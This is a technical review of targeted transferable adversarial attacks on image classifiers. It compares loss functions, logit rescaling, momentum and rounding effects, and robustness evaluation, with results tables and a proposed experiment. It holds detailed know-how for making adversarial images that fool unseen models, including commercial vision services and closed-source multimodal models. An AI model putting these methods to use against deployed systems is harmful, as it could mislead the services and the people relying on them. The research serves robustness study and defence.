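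Avoiding saturation does not guarantee good transfer. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Carlini-Wagner loss, which directly widens the gap between the target's logit and the runner-up's. This loss keeps a constant gradient as the gap grows, but it did consistently worse than the logit loss and, early in the attack, worse than cross-entropy. They suspect that pushing down other classes interferes with raising the target's logit. The results for moderate temperatures don't fit that explanation well, because moderate temperatures also push down other classes and still beat the logit loss.

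Rescaling should help less in untargeted attacks, where the gradient is weak only at the start. In a 20-iteration test by Weng and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, margin-based calibration raised untargeted success from 85.2% to 87.4% on DenseNet-121, from 82.7% to 84.6% on VGG-16 and from 51.3% to 52.8% on Inception-v3.

### Combining the rescalings

Weng and colleagues also tried their methods in pairs. Adding a temperature to margin-based calibration changed almost nothing. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the combination with a temperature of 5 reached 77.2%, between the 76.5% and 77.8% of its two parts. They attribute this to the similarity of the two gradient directions. There may be a simpler reason, depending on how they combined the two, for which the paper gives no formula. If the attacker divides by $T$ first and then computes the gap from the divided logits, the temperature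 cancels:

$$\frac{z_i/T}{m/T} = \frac{z_i}{m}.$$

Combinations with the angle-based loss did better. Combined with margin-based calibration, the angle-based loss averaged 25.0% over the twelve pairs, one percentage point more than margin-based calibration alone. It also no longer failed with VGG-16 as the source model, reaching 14.6% on DenseNet-121.

The angle-based loss with a temperature of 5 did best on the stronger surrogates. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it reached 61.9%, compared with 47.2% for margin-based calibration. From the deeper ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, it reached 72.6%, compared with 62.2% for the angle-based loss with margin-based calibration. These gains of 10 to 15 points are larger than any that margin-based calibration adds to the logit loss, and this combination doesn't use the top-two gap. But from VGG-16, it reached at most 2.3% after 300 iterations.

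### Easy and hard targets

Which loss works best depends on how high the surrogate model ranks the target class for the original image. Zhao and colleagues chose targets by this rank, and Weng and colleagues repeated the test with their own methods added, transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Loss and test | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
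| Cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit loss, Zhao and colleagues | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |
| Cross-entropy, Weng and colleagues | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| Logit loss, Weng and colleagues | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |
| Temperature of 5, Weng and colleagues | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 58.8% |
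| Margin-based calibration, Weng and colleagues | 87.4% | 81.7% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 43.1% | 23.0% |

In the earlier test, cross-entropy led on second-ranked targets, but that lead was gone by the tenth rank. Anyone comparing the losses on only the easiest targets would have picked the wrong one for most attacks.

In the later test, the logit loss's rates are within 2 points of the earlier ones at every rank. But the cross-entropy rates are 12 to 23 points lower than before, and cross-entropy no longer beats the logit loss even for second-ranked targets. The two papers describe the same setting, so it is odd that only one loss's rates changed this much.

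The later test also disagrees with the main comparison in the same paper on two losses, cross-entropy and margin-based calibration. The main comparison uses the target assigned to each image, which later papers describe as random, so its rates should be close to an average over all ranks. Interpolating between the six ranks gives about 70% for the logit loss and 74% for a temperature of 5, reasonably close to the 71.8% and 77.8% in the main comparison. But it gives 25% for cross-entropy, compared with 42.7% in the main comparison, and 52% for margin-based calibration, compared with 76.5%. The rank test may have used different settings for these two losses, such as fewer iterations.

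In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Zeng, Cui and colleagues ran a separate test in which the target was always the class the network ranked least likely. Transfer success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 25.8% for cross-entropy, 51.6% for the logit loss and 52.3% for an attack labelled "Margin". The cross-entropy figure agrees with the 25.1% that Zhao and colleagues found, not with the later 7.0%, and "Margin" shows no sign of a collapse. However, the paper describes "Margin" as dividing the logits by a temperature, so the test may have used a fixed temperature instead of the top-two gap. Even so, the apparent weakness of margin-based calibration on low-ranked targets may not be real, because it rests on a single row of results that conflicts with the main comparison.

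### Several surrogates at once

Attackers can build an image on several surrogates at once, which usually improves transfer. Zhao and colleagues first did this with six networks from the Inception and ResNet families, holding out one at a time as the unseen model. After 20 iterations, the success rate was 57.8% with the logit loss and 51.6% with cross-entropy, but after 100 the rates were 88.1% and 87.7%. On ResNet-101, cross-entropy did slightly better. When the surrogates include close relatives of the unseen model, most images transfer even with a loss that saturates.

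They then used four networks with different architectures, holding out one at a time, and the logit loss was again clearly better. Weng and colleagues repeated this harder test with equal weights for the three surrogates. A temperature of 5 and margin-based calibration each beat the logit loss on all four held-out networks. The Poincaré and triplet loss did worst. They published these results only as curves, without exact rates.

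Margin-based calibration did less well on Google Cloud Vision. Weng and colleagues used each method to build 100 adversarial images against all four networks at once. The service returned the target label for 16 images with the logit loss, 15 with a temperature of 5 and 12 with margin-based calibration. The true label disappeared from the results for 51, 53 and 42 images, respectively. With only 100 images per method, a difference of four successes could be due to chance, but this test gives no evidence that either rescaling beats the logit loss.

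### Tests by other groups

The next table lists the tests that include both the logit loss and some version of rescaling from *Logit Margin Matters*. Each row averages over different networks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Margin-based calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, 12 pairs | 9.5% | 22.4% | 24.0% |
| *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, 4 surrogates and 16 networks | Not tested | 31.0% | 32.6% |
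| *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 12 pairs | 9.8% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 16 pairs | 7.9% | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 12 unseen networks and defences | Not tested | 11.2% | 11.0% |

Rescaling's advantage over cross-entropy is well supported. Its small advantage over the logit loss appears in the two papers whose first author is Juanjuan Weng, but not in the other three.

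The last three rows are weaker evidence than they look. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* and *Everywhere Attack* come from the same four researchers and share many identical baseline rates, so they amount to roughly one test. Both used 200 iterations instead of 300. In the original study, margin-based calibration was still improving late in the runs, so a shorter attack could put it at a disadvantage, although it was already slightly ahead of the logit loss on average after 100 iterations. Neither paper makes clear whether its "Margin" attack used the top-two gap or a fixed temperature.

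The same uncertainty affects the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, because it describes the temperature, the top-two gap and the angle-based loss under one name, "Logit Margin", and reports only one row of results. Its published averages, 14.8% for the logit loss and 14.5% for "Logit Margin", include the surrogate. The averages in the table, 11.2% and 11.0%, exclude it.

In that benchmark, both attacks also had low success on their own surrogate, ResNet-50, fooling it only 57.2% and 56.5% of the time. In the 2024 paper on normalised calibration, a similar attack with the logit loss succeeded on its ResNet-50 surrogate 98.9% of the time. The benchmark paper recommends newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation and describes them as more robust. If these tests used those weights, the surrogate may have been harder to fool. Transfer was also low, with the logit loss reaching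 22.8% on VGG-16, compared with about 62% in the older tests. Because both attacks failed so often on their own surrogate, these results are weak evidence of how they compare when they work.

The results in favour of margin-based calibration are not very precise either. In the 2024 paper, it beat the logit loss by 2.3 points when the attack images were transferred from ResNet-50, 2.8 from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a version trained on adversarial images to resist them), 1.2 from DenseNet-121 and 0.3 from Inception-v3. A temperature of 5 did equally well overall, and the paper's own normalised calibration did about one point better on average. But the paper reports that method's rate from DenseNet-121 as 26.1% in one table and 25.3% in another, apparently for the same attack, so its ranking of the rescaling methods depends on differences about as small as this discrepancy.

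### Adding the rescaling to stronger attacks

Several newer attacks change a part of the procedure other than the loss, so an attacker can combine them with any of the losses above.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* adds a short fine-tuning stage after 160 ordinary iterations. For a few more iterations, the attacker adjusts the image to strengthen features in a middle layer of the surrogate that support the target and weaken those that support the original class. The attacker then takes a weighted average of the images from this stage instead of keeping only the last one.

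The everywhere attack is based on the observation that different networks use different parts of the image to detect the target. It divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random in each iteration. It makes a separate image from each chosen block by filling the rest with the dataset's average colour. The attacker then optimises all nine together with the full image, so that many parts of the image come to resemble the target. Each iteration therefore processes ten images instead of one.

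| Added step | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Margin-based calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with averaging | 9.8% to 24.6% | 21.7% to 30.4% | 21.3% to 31.4% |
| Everywhere attack | 7.9% to 20.9% | 18.1% to 27.9% | 18.3% to 28.4% |

Plain cross-entropy with either fine-tuning or the everywhere attack does better than margin-based calibration alone. The choice of loss still matters with these additions, but less. Fine-tuning cuts margin-based calibration's lead over cross-entropy from 11.5 points to 6.8, and the everywhere attack cuts it from 10.4 to 7.5.

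The two remedies probably overlap, at least for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning finds the features that support the target by differentiating the target's logit, not its softmax probability, so the final iterations have a useful gradient even if cross-entropy had saturated by the end of the ordinary attack. This would explain why cross-entropy gains the most from fine-tuning, but weaker attacks also have more room to improve.

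Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, noticed that perturbations that work on many different images also tend to transfer better. To encourage this generality with only one image, they add the same perturbation to the full image and to a random crop enlarged to full size. The loss combines a classification loss for both versions, such as cross-entropy, with a term that makes their internal features similar. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, this attack averaged 20.9%, compared with 18.3% for "Margin".

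The rescaling keeps some of its advantage when combined with other input changes. Weng and colleagues combined it with object-based diverse input, which projects the image onto a 3D object such as a pillow or a book and renders it from random viewpoints. The table gives average rates on nine unseen networks.

| Surrogate | Logit loss | Temperature of 5 | Margin-based calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
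| ResNet-50 | 53.4% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| VGG-16 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 16.9% | 17.7% | 16.3% |

Margin-based calibration raises the success rate by 3 to 4 points with the first three surrogates and does not raise it with Inception-v3, much as in the main comparison. The 3D rendering makes a much larger difference. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and the logit loss, the success rate in the main comparison was at most 13.9% on any unseen network. With 3D rendering, it averages 37.7% across nine networks, even though two of them are adversarially trained and never output the target.

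Clean feature mixup has a similarly large effect. It randomly mixes features of unaltered images into those of the adversarial image during each forward pass, so the perturbation has to produce the target despite this interference. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, it averaged 35.7%, about twice the rate of "Margin" or the logit loss, and 46.0% when combined with the everywhere attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 32.4% on unseen models, about three times the rate of either loss.

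Wang and colleagues conclude from such results that changing a network's intermediate features consistently beats changing its output logits, but in their own tests a method that fine-tunes intermediate features averaged 13.3%, less than the logit loss. The highest average in their targeted tests, 56.6%, came from L2T, which searches for good combinations of image transformations and was originally an untargeted attack.

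Better rescaling can still improve clean feature mixup. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, replacing the logit loss with normalised calibration raised its average transfer rate from 58.2% to 62.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 49.2% to 53.5% with DenseNet-121. It made no difference with Inception-v3. The gain also depends on the rest of the attack. Normalised calibration did slightly worse than the logit loss with all four surrogates when combined with a method that averages gradients over several darkened copies of the image.

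This result says more about moderate temperatures than about the top-two gap. Normalised calibration divides the logits by

$$C = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{2\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the logits and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The "margin" here is the leader's distance from the average logit, not from the runner-up. Doubling every logit leaves $C$ unchanged, so unlike the top-two gap, this divisor does not grow with the overall scale of the logits. It also has an upper limit. The largest of $N$ numbers can be at most $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations above their mean, so with 1,000 classes $C$ cannot exceed 15.8. In effect, the method picks a temperature below 16 for each image. Fixed temperatures of 5 and 10 already did well in the main comparison.

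Rescaling also helps attackers who train a generator, a network that produces the perturbation for any image in a single pass. Weng and colleagues trained generators against ResNet-50 for ten targets and tested them on nearly 50,000 photographs. On four unseen networks, the average success rate was 76.0% with cross-entropy, 86.2% with margin-based calibration, 90.2% with a temperature of 5 and 93.6% with the angle-based loss. An earlier generator method, which uses a more elaborate loss and needs pictures of the target class, reached 79.7%. Rescaling by the top-two gap, as margin-based calibration does, again did no better than a fixed temperature.

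### Vision transformers and defended models

The four networks in the standard test are all convolutional. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches through attention, have since become common. Most targeted attacks transfer poorly to them.

Weng and colleagues used one transformer, ViT-B/16, as the surrogate and another, DeiT-B, as the unseen model. After 20 iterations, every loss succeeded on the surrogate for all images. On the unseen model, the success rates were 1.1% for both cross-entropy and the logit loss, 1.7% for a temperature of 5, and 1.5% for margin-based calibration. If they used the standard 1,000 images, margin-based calibration beat cross-entropy by four images. They stopped at 20 iterations because longer attacks fitted the surrogate too closely. Stopping then removes the long late phase, when rescaling helps most on convolutional networks.

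Attacks from convolutional networks to transformers do a little better. From ResNet-50 to the transformer Swin, Zeng and colleagues measured success rates of 5.2% for cross-entropy, 13.4% for the logit loss, 16.5% for "Margin" and 41.5% for clean feature mixup. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the average success rate over four transformers was 10.8% for the logit loss, 10.2% for "Logit Margin" and 42.4% for clean feature mixup.

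The 2024 paper on normalised calibration lets us compare the effects of the surrogate, feature mixing and the loss. Its form of feature mixing removes the strongest component of the clean features before mixing them in. The table gives the average rate over the five transformers that the paper used as unseen models.

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
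| Random resizing, logit loss | 5.7% | 29.1% |
| Feature mixing added, logit loss | 22.6% | 52.7% |
| Feature mixing added, normalised calibration | 25.1% | 56.9% |

Switching to the adversarially trained surrogate adds 23 to 32 points and feature mixing adds 17 to 24, but changing the loss adds only 3 to 4. The comparison starts from the logit loss, so it leaves out the larger gain from replacing cross-entropy.

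Results against defended models are mixed. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Weng and colleagues found targeted success rates of 3.5% with cross-entropy, 11.0% with the logit loss and 13.2% with margin-based calibration. Against a ResNet-50 preceded by a network meant to remove perturbations, the rates were 7.8%, 11.8% and 13.5%. Wang and colleagues tested five defences, and on four of them neither the logit loss nor "Logit Margin" exceeded 0.1%. Clean feature mixup stayed below 1% on the same four, so the loss is not the main obstacle there.

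### Attacks without a softmax over classes

Softmax saturation does not arise in some targeted attacks on newer systems. Vision-language models answer questions about images in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of classes to choose from. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a target image instead of a target label. Its surrogates are public image encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. The attacker changes the source image until its embedding resembles the target's, then submits it to a commercial model whose weights are secret.

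The main part of their loss uses the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, and further terms match smaller regions of the images. The loss involves no target probability or competing classes, so a large lead over other classes cannot weaken the gradient, and there is no top-two gap to divide by. The gradient still vanishes as the two vectors come to point in the same direction, as it does with the angle-based loss.

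## If only the sign of the gradient is used, why does rescaling help?

The sign method moves a colour value just as far for a tiny gradient as for a large one, so the shrinking factor $1-p_t$ should not stop an attack, and dividing the logits should not help. Rescaling could still help because momentum makes the gradient's size matter, because rescaling changes the gradient's direction, or because it reduces rounding errors. The published results suggest that both momentum and direction contribute, but no published study appears to have separated these explanations.

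### Why the size should cancel

Suppose three colour values have gradients of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If saturation multiplies them all by 0.0004, their signs stay the same, so the plain sign method takes the same step. The momentum formula of Dong and colleagues divides the gradient at each iteration by its L1 norm before adding it to the running total, which gives −0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 with or without the factor. Smoothing the gradient doesn't change this, because the smoothed gradient shrinks by the same factor. Random resizing changes the factor from one iteration to the next, but the division removes it each time.

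Rewriting the loss makes the puzzle sharper. Let

$$G = z_t - \log\sum_{i\neq t} e^{z_i},$$

which is the target's lead over the runner-up, slightly reduced to account for the other rivals. For the logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$ with the first class as the target, the lead is 8 and $G$ is 7.86. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through $G$:

$$L = \log(1+e^{-G}), \qquad \nabla L = -(1-p_t)\,\nabla G.$$

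An attacker could instead minimise $-G$, whose gradient with respect to the target's logit is always −1 and so never vanishes. With normalised momentum and exact arithmetic, this attack would take the same steps as cross-entropy and produce the same images. If the experiments followed the published formulas, cross-entropy was already equivalent to a loss with no vanishing gradient.

Weng and colleagues equate the logit loss with high-temperature cross-entropy because the sign method ignores the positive factor $1/T$. The sign method also ignores the positive factor $1-p_t$, but they still attribute the poor transfer of cross-entropy to the vanishing gradient. *S⁴ST* (2024), a later paper on targeted transfer, gives the same explanation and repeats the derivation at the feature layer.

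The best-known measurements of gradient size do not resolve this. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues plot the gradient's size for three losses, relative to the first iteration. They conclude that the logit loss keeps relatively large gradients while cross-entropy does not. But they measure size by the L1 norm, and their momentum formula divides each gradient by that norm. If their code follows that formula, the plotted difference in size has no effect on the attack.

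### If momentum adds up raw gradients

The gradient's size matters again if the code doesn't divide each gradient by its size before adding it to the running total. Suppose the first ten gradients have size 1 and point the same way, so the total reaches 10. If saturation then shrinks the gradients to size 0.0004, the next 290 add at most 0.12. The total's sign can then change only for colour values whose early total was close to zero. With the division, the same 290 could add up to 290 and easily reverse the early ones.

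If the total froze, the attack would soon stop changing the image. With a step of 2 and a limit of 16, every colour value moving in a constant direction reaches its limit within 16 steps, wherever it starts, and clipping then undoes each further step.

This is close to what Li and colleagues call noise curing. However, their evidence comes from the normalised method, where the division has removed the shrinking factor, so that factor cannot explain the similarity between successive perturbations.

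Momentum alone makes successive steps similar. Suppose every new gradient has size 1 and is at right angles to the total so far. After $k$ iterations the total has length $\sqrt{k}$, and the cosine similarity between it and the next total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}.$$

After 19 iterations this is 0.97, even though the new gradients are unrelated to the old ones. Taking signs would lower it somewhat. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) found the same effect in attacks that raise the loss, where a successful attack does not make the gradient vanish. Once momentum had built up over a few iterations, the directions from different iterations became consistent and stayed consistent.

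Li and colleagues' runs were also too short to show much about saturation. In their plot of ten images over 20 iterations, the axis for the target's average probability ends at 0.7, so $1-p_t$ still averaged at least 0.3. A second plot shows the size of the cross-entropy gradient at the pixels, relative to the first iteration. Its axis stops at one-eighth, so the gradient shrank at most eightfold, far less than the 2,500-fold drop in the example above.

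Their paper gives the normalised formula but omits the division from its algorithm, which shows how easy that step is to miss. Zhao and colleagues also give the normalised formula, and Weng and colleagues built their attacks on Zhao's released code. It is unclear whether that code performs the division, and neither paper discusses it.

### Signs that the size did matter

The results at low temperatures suggest that something in these experiments depended on the gradient's size. At very low temperatures, the attack's direction becomes that of the Carlini-Wagner loss. At a temperature of 0.5, a normalised attack's direction lies between those of ordinary cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss, so it should transfer about as well as attacks with either loss.

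A temperature of 0.5 did much worse than both cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss. In Weng and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average transfer rate over three unseen models was 48.4% for the logit loss, 25.5% for cross-entropy and 11.0% for a temperature of 0.5. In an early version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner loss as 20% worse than the logit loss on average with this surrogate. That puts it at about 28% if they mean percentage points and about 39% if they mean a relative drop. Either way, if only the gradient's direction mattered, the rate at a temperature of 0.5 should be well above 11%. At that temperature, the gradient shrinks after half as large a lead, which would explain the low rate if the gradient's size matters. The comparison uses figures from two papers, but they report similar rates for the losses they both tested.

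The plateau in the target's margin under cross-entropy is also more simply explained if the attack adds raw gradients to its running total than if it normalises them first. With normalised gradients, the attack would still be taking full-sized steps to increase $G$, and it would have room to improve, because the logit loss produced images with wider margins within the same pixel limit. It could still stall if its steps kept overshooting or if it had reached a local optimum.

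Vanishing gradients cannot have stopped the attack completely. The cross-entropy transfer rate kept rising well after the first 20 iterations, so the images must have kept changing. The logits also kept falling after their peak, which they would not do for a fixed image.

Random resizing may explain why the attack slows down without stopping. Some resized copies will lower the target's probability and so increase the gradient. If one iteration in 20 had a gradient of size 0.1 and the rest had a size of 0.0004, the last 290 iterations could add about 1.6 to the total instead of 0.12. The total could then change mainly when the target's lead shrank, which would tend to keep the margin near a fixed level.

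With raw gradients, margin-based calibration would have a different problem, because one early near tie could produce a gradient large enough to dominate the run. When the top two logits differ by 0.05 and the target does not yet lead, the gradient with respect to the target logit has a magnitude of at least 14.6. When they differ by 50, the magnitude is at most 0.02, so 290 such iterations would add up to at most 5.8. This might be why margin-based calibration did worse than a temperature of 5 after 100 iterations in transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, though there could be other causes.

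### Evidence that direction matters too

Zhao and colleagues' unlimited attacks from random noise show that the running total cannot be the whole explanation. They ran these attacks without momentum because earlier work had found that it did harm in this setting. The attacks ran for 200 iterations, and each rate is an average over 4,000 images with random targets. The table compares the results with their standard attacks from ResNet-50, which used momentum.

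| Attack and unseen model | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With momentum, DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 72.5% | 29.9 points |
| With momentum, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 62.7% | 32.3 points |
| Without momentum, DenseNet-121 | 69.3% | 84.1% | 14.8 points |
| Without momentum, VGG-16 | 54.1% | 74.2% | 20.1 points |

Without momentum, each step depends only on the signs of the current gradient, so the gradient's size has no effect except through rounding. Cross-entropy still did 15 to 20 points worse. The difference was about twice as large in one of the standard tests with momentum, which is consistent with momentum causing part of the problem. But the attacks with and without momentum also differ in many other ways, such as the starting image and the pixel limit, so we can't work out momentum's share from this table.

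Rescaling changes the gradient's direction by spreading the downward push over the logits of more rival classes. The Carlini-Wagner loss instead pushes down only the runner-up's logit. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the target's lead grows, unless the attacker sets a lead beyond which the loss stops changing. Saturation therefore cannot explain why it performs worse than the logit loss. This suggests that its gradient direction is less useful.

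The Poincaré and triplet loss also did poorly, even though its gradient didn't vanish. Li and colleagues measured a mild growth in its gradient, but in Weng and colleagues' main comparison, attacks using this loss transferred barely better on average than those using cross-entropy.

The gradient's direction also explains why transfer from ResNet-50 falls at temperatures above 5. A higher temperature delays saturation further, so if only the gradient's size mattered, transfer should have levelled off.

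Momentum does not explain the results for second-ranked targets as easily. In Zhao and colleagues' test, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on these targets. They start close to the top, so cross-entropy should saturate early and suffer most from a frozen momentum total. An early freeze might do little damage when there is one main competing class and the first few steps already point away from it. This evidence is weak, though, because Weng and colleagues did not reproduce cross-entropy's lead.

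Step size appears to matter little. Zhao and colleagues varied it from 1 to 5 and found that larger steps helped only slightly and that the logit loss performed best at every setting. If cross-entropy failed because it moved the pixels too slowly, a step five times as large should have helped it more.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, so $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 when the target's lead is large enough. The upward push on the target then disappears. This changes the gradient's direction, not just its size, so taking the sign does not repair it.

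With 32-bit numbers, $p_t$ rounds to 1 only when the target leads by about 17 logits or more, and cross-entropy's average margin levelled off near 10. At that margin, $1-p_t$ is at least about 0.0009, thousands of times larger than the rounding error. Some images may have had leads far above average, so rounding could have affected a few of them. Rounding could matter more if the code used 16-bit numbers, for which $p_t$ rounds to 1 at a lead of about 8. The papers do not mention reduced precision, and 32 bits is the usual default.

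### Does a wider margin cause transfer?

Weng and colleagues argue for rescaling on the grounds that a wider margin on the surrogate improves transfer. However, an attack that keeps adding features of the target would both widen the margin and improve transfer, even if the margin itself had no effect on transfer.

A larger raw margin cannot directly cause better transfer. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the surrogate's last layer by 10 makes every logit and margin ten times as large, but the signs of the logit loss's gradient stay the same. The attack therefore produces the same images, which transfer equally well. At most, the margin indicates how far the image's features have moved towards the target.

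The margin is also an imperfect indicator of transfer. Under cross-entropy, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 increased by half between iterations 20 and 100, although the margin levelled off early. The margins and transfer rates come from different sets of images, but the difference in timing suggests that an attack can improve transfer without widening the margin.

The attack with the highest logits does not transfer best. In Weng and colleagues' plots for ResNet-50, the logits reach at most about 120 with a temperature of 5, 160 with a temperature of 20 and 175 with the logit loss. Transfer to DenseNet-121 is best with a temperature of 5, followed by a temperature of 20 and then the logit loss. The logit loss also raises the logits of competing classes, so high logits do not always mean wide margins, and the paper does not give the final margins as numbers.

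The Carlini-Wagner loss comes closest to a direct test, because it is designed only to widen the top-two gap. Zhao and colleagues also varied the lead at which this loss stops widening the gap. Raising that lead generally improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. Wider gaps may not be the cause of that decline, because removing the limit altogether worked about as well as the better settings. They did not report the gaps that the attacks reached.

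A better test would compare images with equal margins. The attacker could save the logit-loss image when its margin first reaches 10 and compare its transfer with that of a cross-entropy image at the same margin. If the two transferred equally well, the margin would be a good predictor of transfer for either loss. If the logit-loss image transferred better, the direction of the attack would matter beyond its effect on the margin.

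### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would run ordinary cross-entropy and margin-based calibration, each with and without dividing every gradient by its L1 norm. It would compute the softmax and its gradient in 64-bit numbers, and repeat the runs in 32-bit to measure the effect of rounding. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of dividing by the norm | Effect of 64-bit numbers | Advantage of rescaling after both changes |
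|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients in momentum | Cross-entropy improves greatly | Little | Small |
| Direction | Little | Little | About as large as before |
| Rounding errors | Little | Cross-entropy improves greatly | Small |

If momentum and direction both matter, dividing by the norm should close part of the difference and leave the rest.

The division has to use each image's own norm. Attack code usually processes images in batches, and dividing a whole batch by a single norm would make a saturated image contribute much less than the others. The gap used for rescaling also has to be treated as a constant, and each version should use the same random resizing.

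The loss $-G$ would be a useful further check. Its gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient but doesn't shrink as that one does, so with raw gradients, any difference between their results would come from gradient size or rounding. The remaining difference between $-G$ and margin-based calibration would come mostly from direction, although their gradient sizes also change differently. With normalised gradients and enough precision, $-G$ and cross-entropy should produce the same images, which would confirm that the code works as intended.

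The experiment would need little computing time. Zhao and colleagues report that 100 iterations take about one second per image on a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016. At that speed, a 300-iteration run on the standard 1,000 images would take about 50 minutes. The four main versions would take a little over three hours, plus some extra time for the 64-bit calculations. The transfer rates of the two losses from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 differ by 34 points, so 1,000 images would be enough to detect even a partial effect.

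The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues already has most of what the experiment needs. It gives the normalised momentum formula, uses that method by default and has public code. But its comparison of targeted losses leaves out plain cross-entropy, so its results do not show how much rescaling helps when the gradients are normalised.

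## Does the same rescaling make robustness tests more accurate?

Dividing the logits by the top-two gap makes robustness tests more accurate. In these tests, researchers attack a defended classifier with full access to its weights and count how often it still gives the right label. One defence seemed to classify 79% of attacked images correctly when the attack used ordinary cross-entropy, but the figure fell to 40% with the rescaled loss. For most other defences, the rescaled loss lowers the measured accuracy by one to four percentage points. Rounding errors explain the large drop but probably not the smaller ones.

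### How a failed attack makes a model look robust

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If the model has no randomness, a successful adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that image, whereas a failed attack proves little because a better one might succeed. The lowest robust accuracy that any attack finds is therefore the closest to the true value.

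Most of these tests use untargeted attacks, whose cross-entropy gradient is weakest at the start, when the model is confident and correct. If the factor $1-p_y$ is small enough, the computer rounds a pixel's gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change that pixel. If this happens at every pixel, the attack returns the original image and the test counts this as a success for the defence, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

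A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about $2^{-24}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. With two classes, $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the gap $m$ reaches $24\ln 2$, or about 17. The term $e^{-m}$ stays nonzero at much larger gaps, because computers can store numbers far smaller than $2^{-24}$.

| Number format | Gap at which $p_y$ rounds to 1 | Gap at which $e^{-m}$ rounds to 0 |
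|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 103 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 744 |

Between the two thresholds, the gradient is wrong but not zero. At a gap of 20 in 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient on the true class's logit should be about two billionths in size, but it rounds to zero. The equal and opposite gradient on the runner-up's logit remains, so the attack raises that logit without also lowering the true class's.

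Rounding matters less at smaller gaps. In 32-bit arithmetic, it can change $1-p_y$ by up to about 30% at a gap of 15, but by only about 0.2% at a gap of 10.

### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner loss

The problem became prominent with defensive distillation, a defence that trains two networks of the same size. The first learns with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$, and the second learns to match the first one's softened probabilities at the same temperature. The temperature is set back to 1 when the second network is in use. In early tests, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

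The second network learns to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual, because training divides them by $T$. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation at $T = 100$ raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. At a temperature of 1, logits this large make nearly all the probabilities round to 0 or 1.

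Their attacks were targeted, so by the formula the cross-entropy gradient on the target's logit should start near −1, however large the logits are. But the computed gradient can be zero or undefined if the code takes the softmax first and then the logarithm, because $p_t$ has already rounded to zero.

The first remedy was to rescale the logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), the same two researchers shrank these inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the classifier assign the chosen label to 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

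Their longer paper drops the softmax and introduces the Carlini-Wagner loss:

$$L_{CW} = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The gradient is −1 on the target's logit and +1 on its strongest rival's until the target leads by $\kappa$, and zero after that. It is always zero on the other logits. With this loss, their attacks reached the target on every distilled network they tried.

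Carlini and Wagner also compared seven losses on an undefended digit classifier. With random targets, attacks using cross-entropy changed the image by an average Euclidean distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for attacks using the logit difference. They attribute the difference to the cross-entropy gradient being tiny near the original image and then growing very quickly. The gradient of the probability $p_t$ behaves this way, but the gradient of $-\log p_t$ does not.

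In their tests, dividing the logits by $T$ repaired an older optimisation attack, but the fast gradient sign method still failed against distillation, and they could not explain why.

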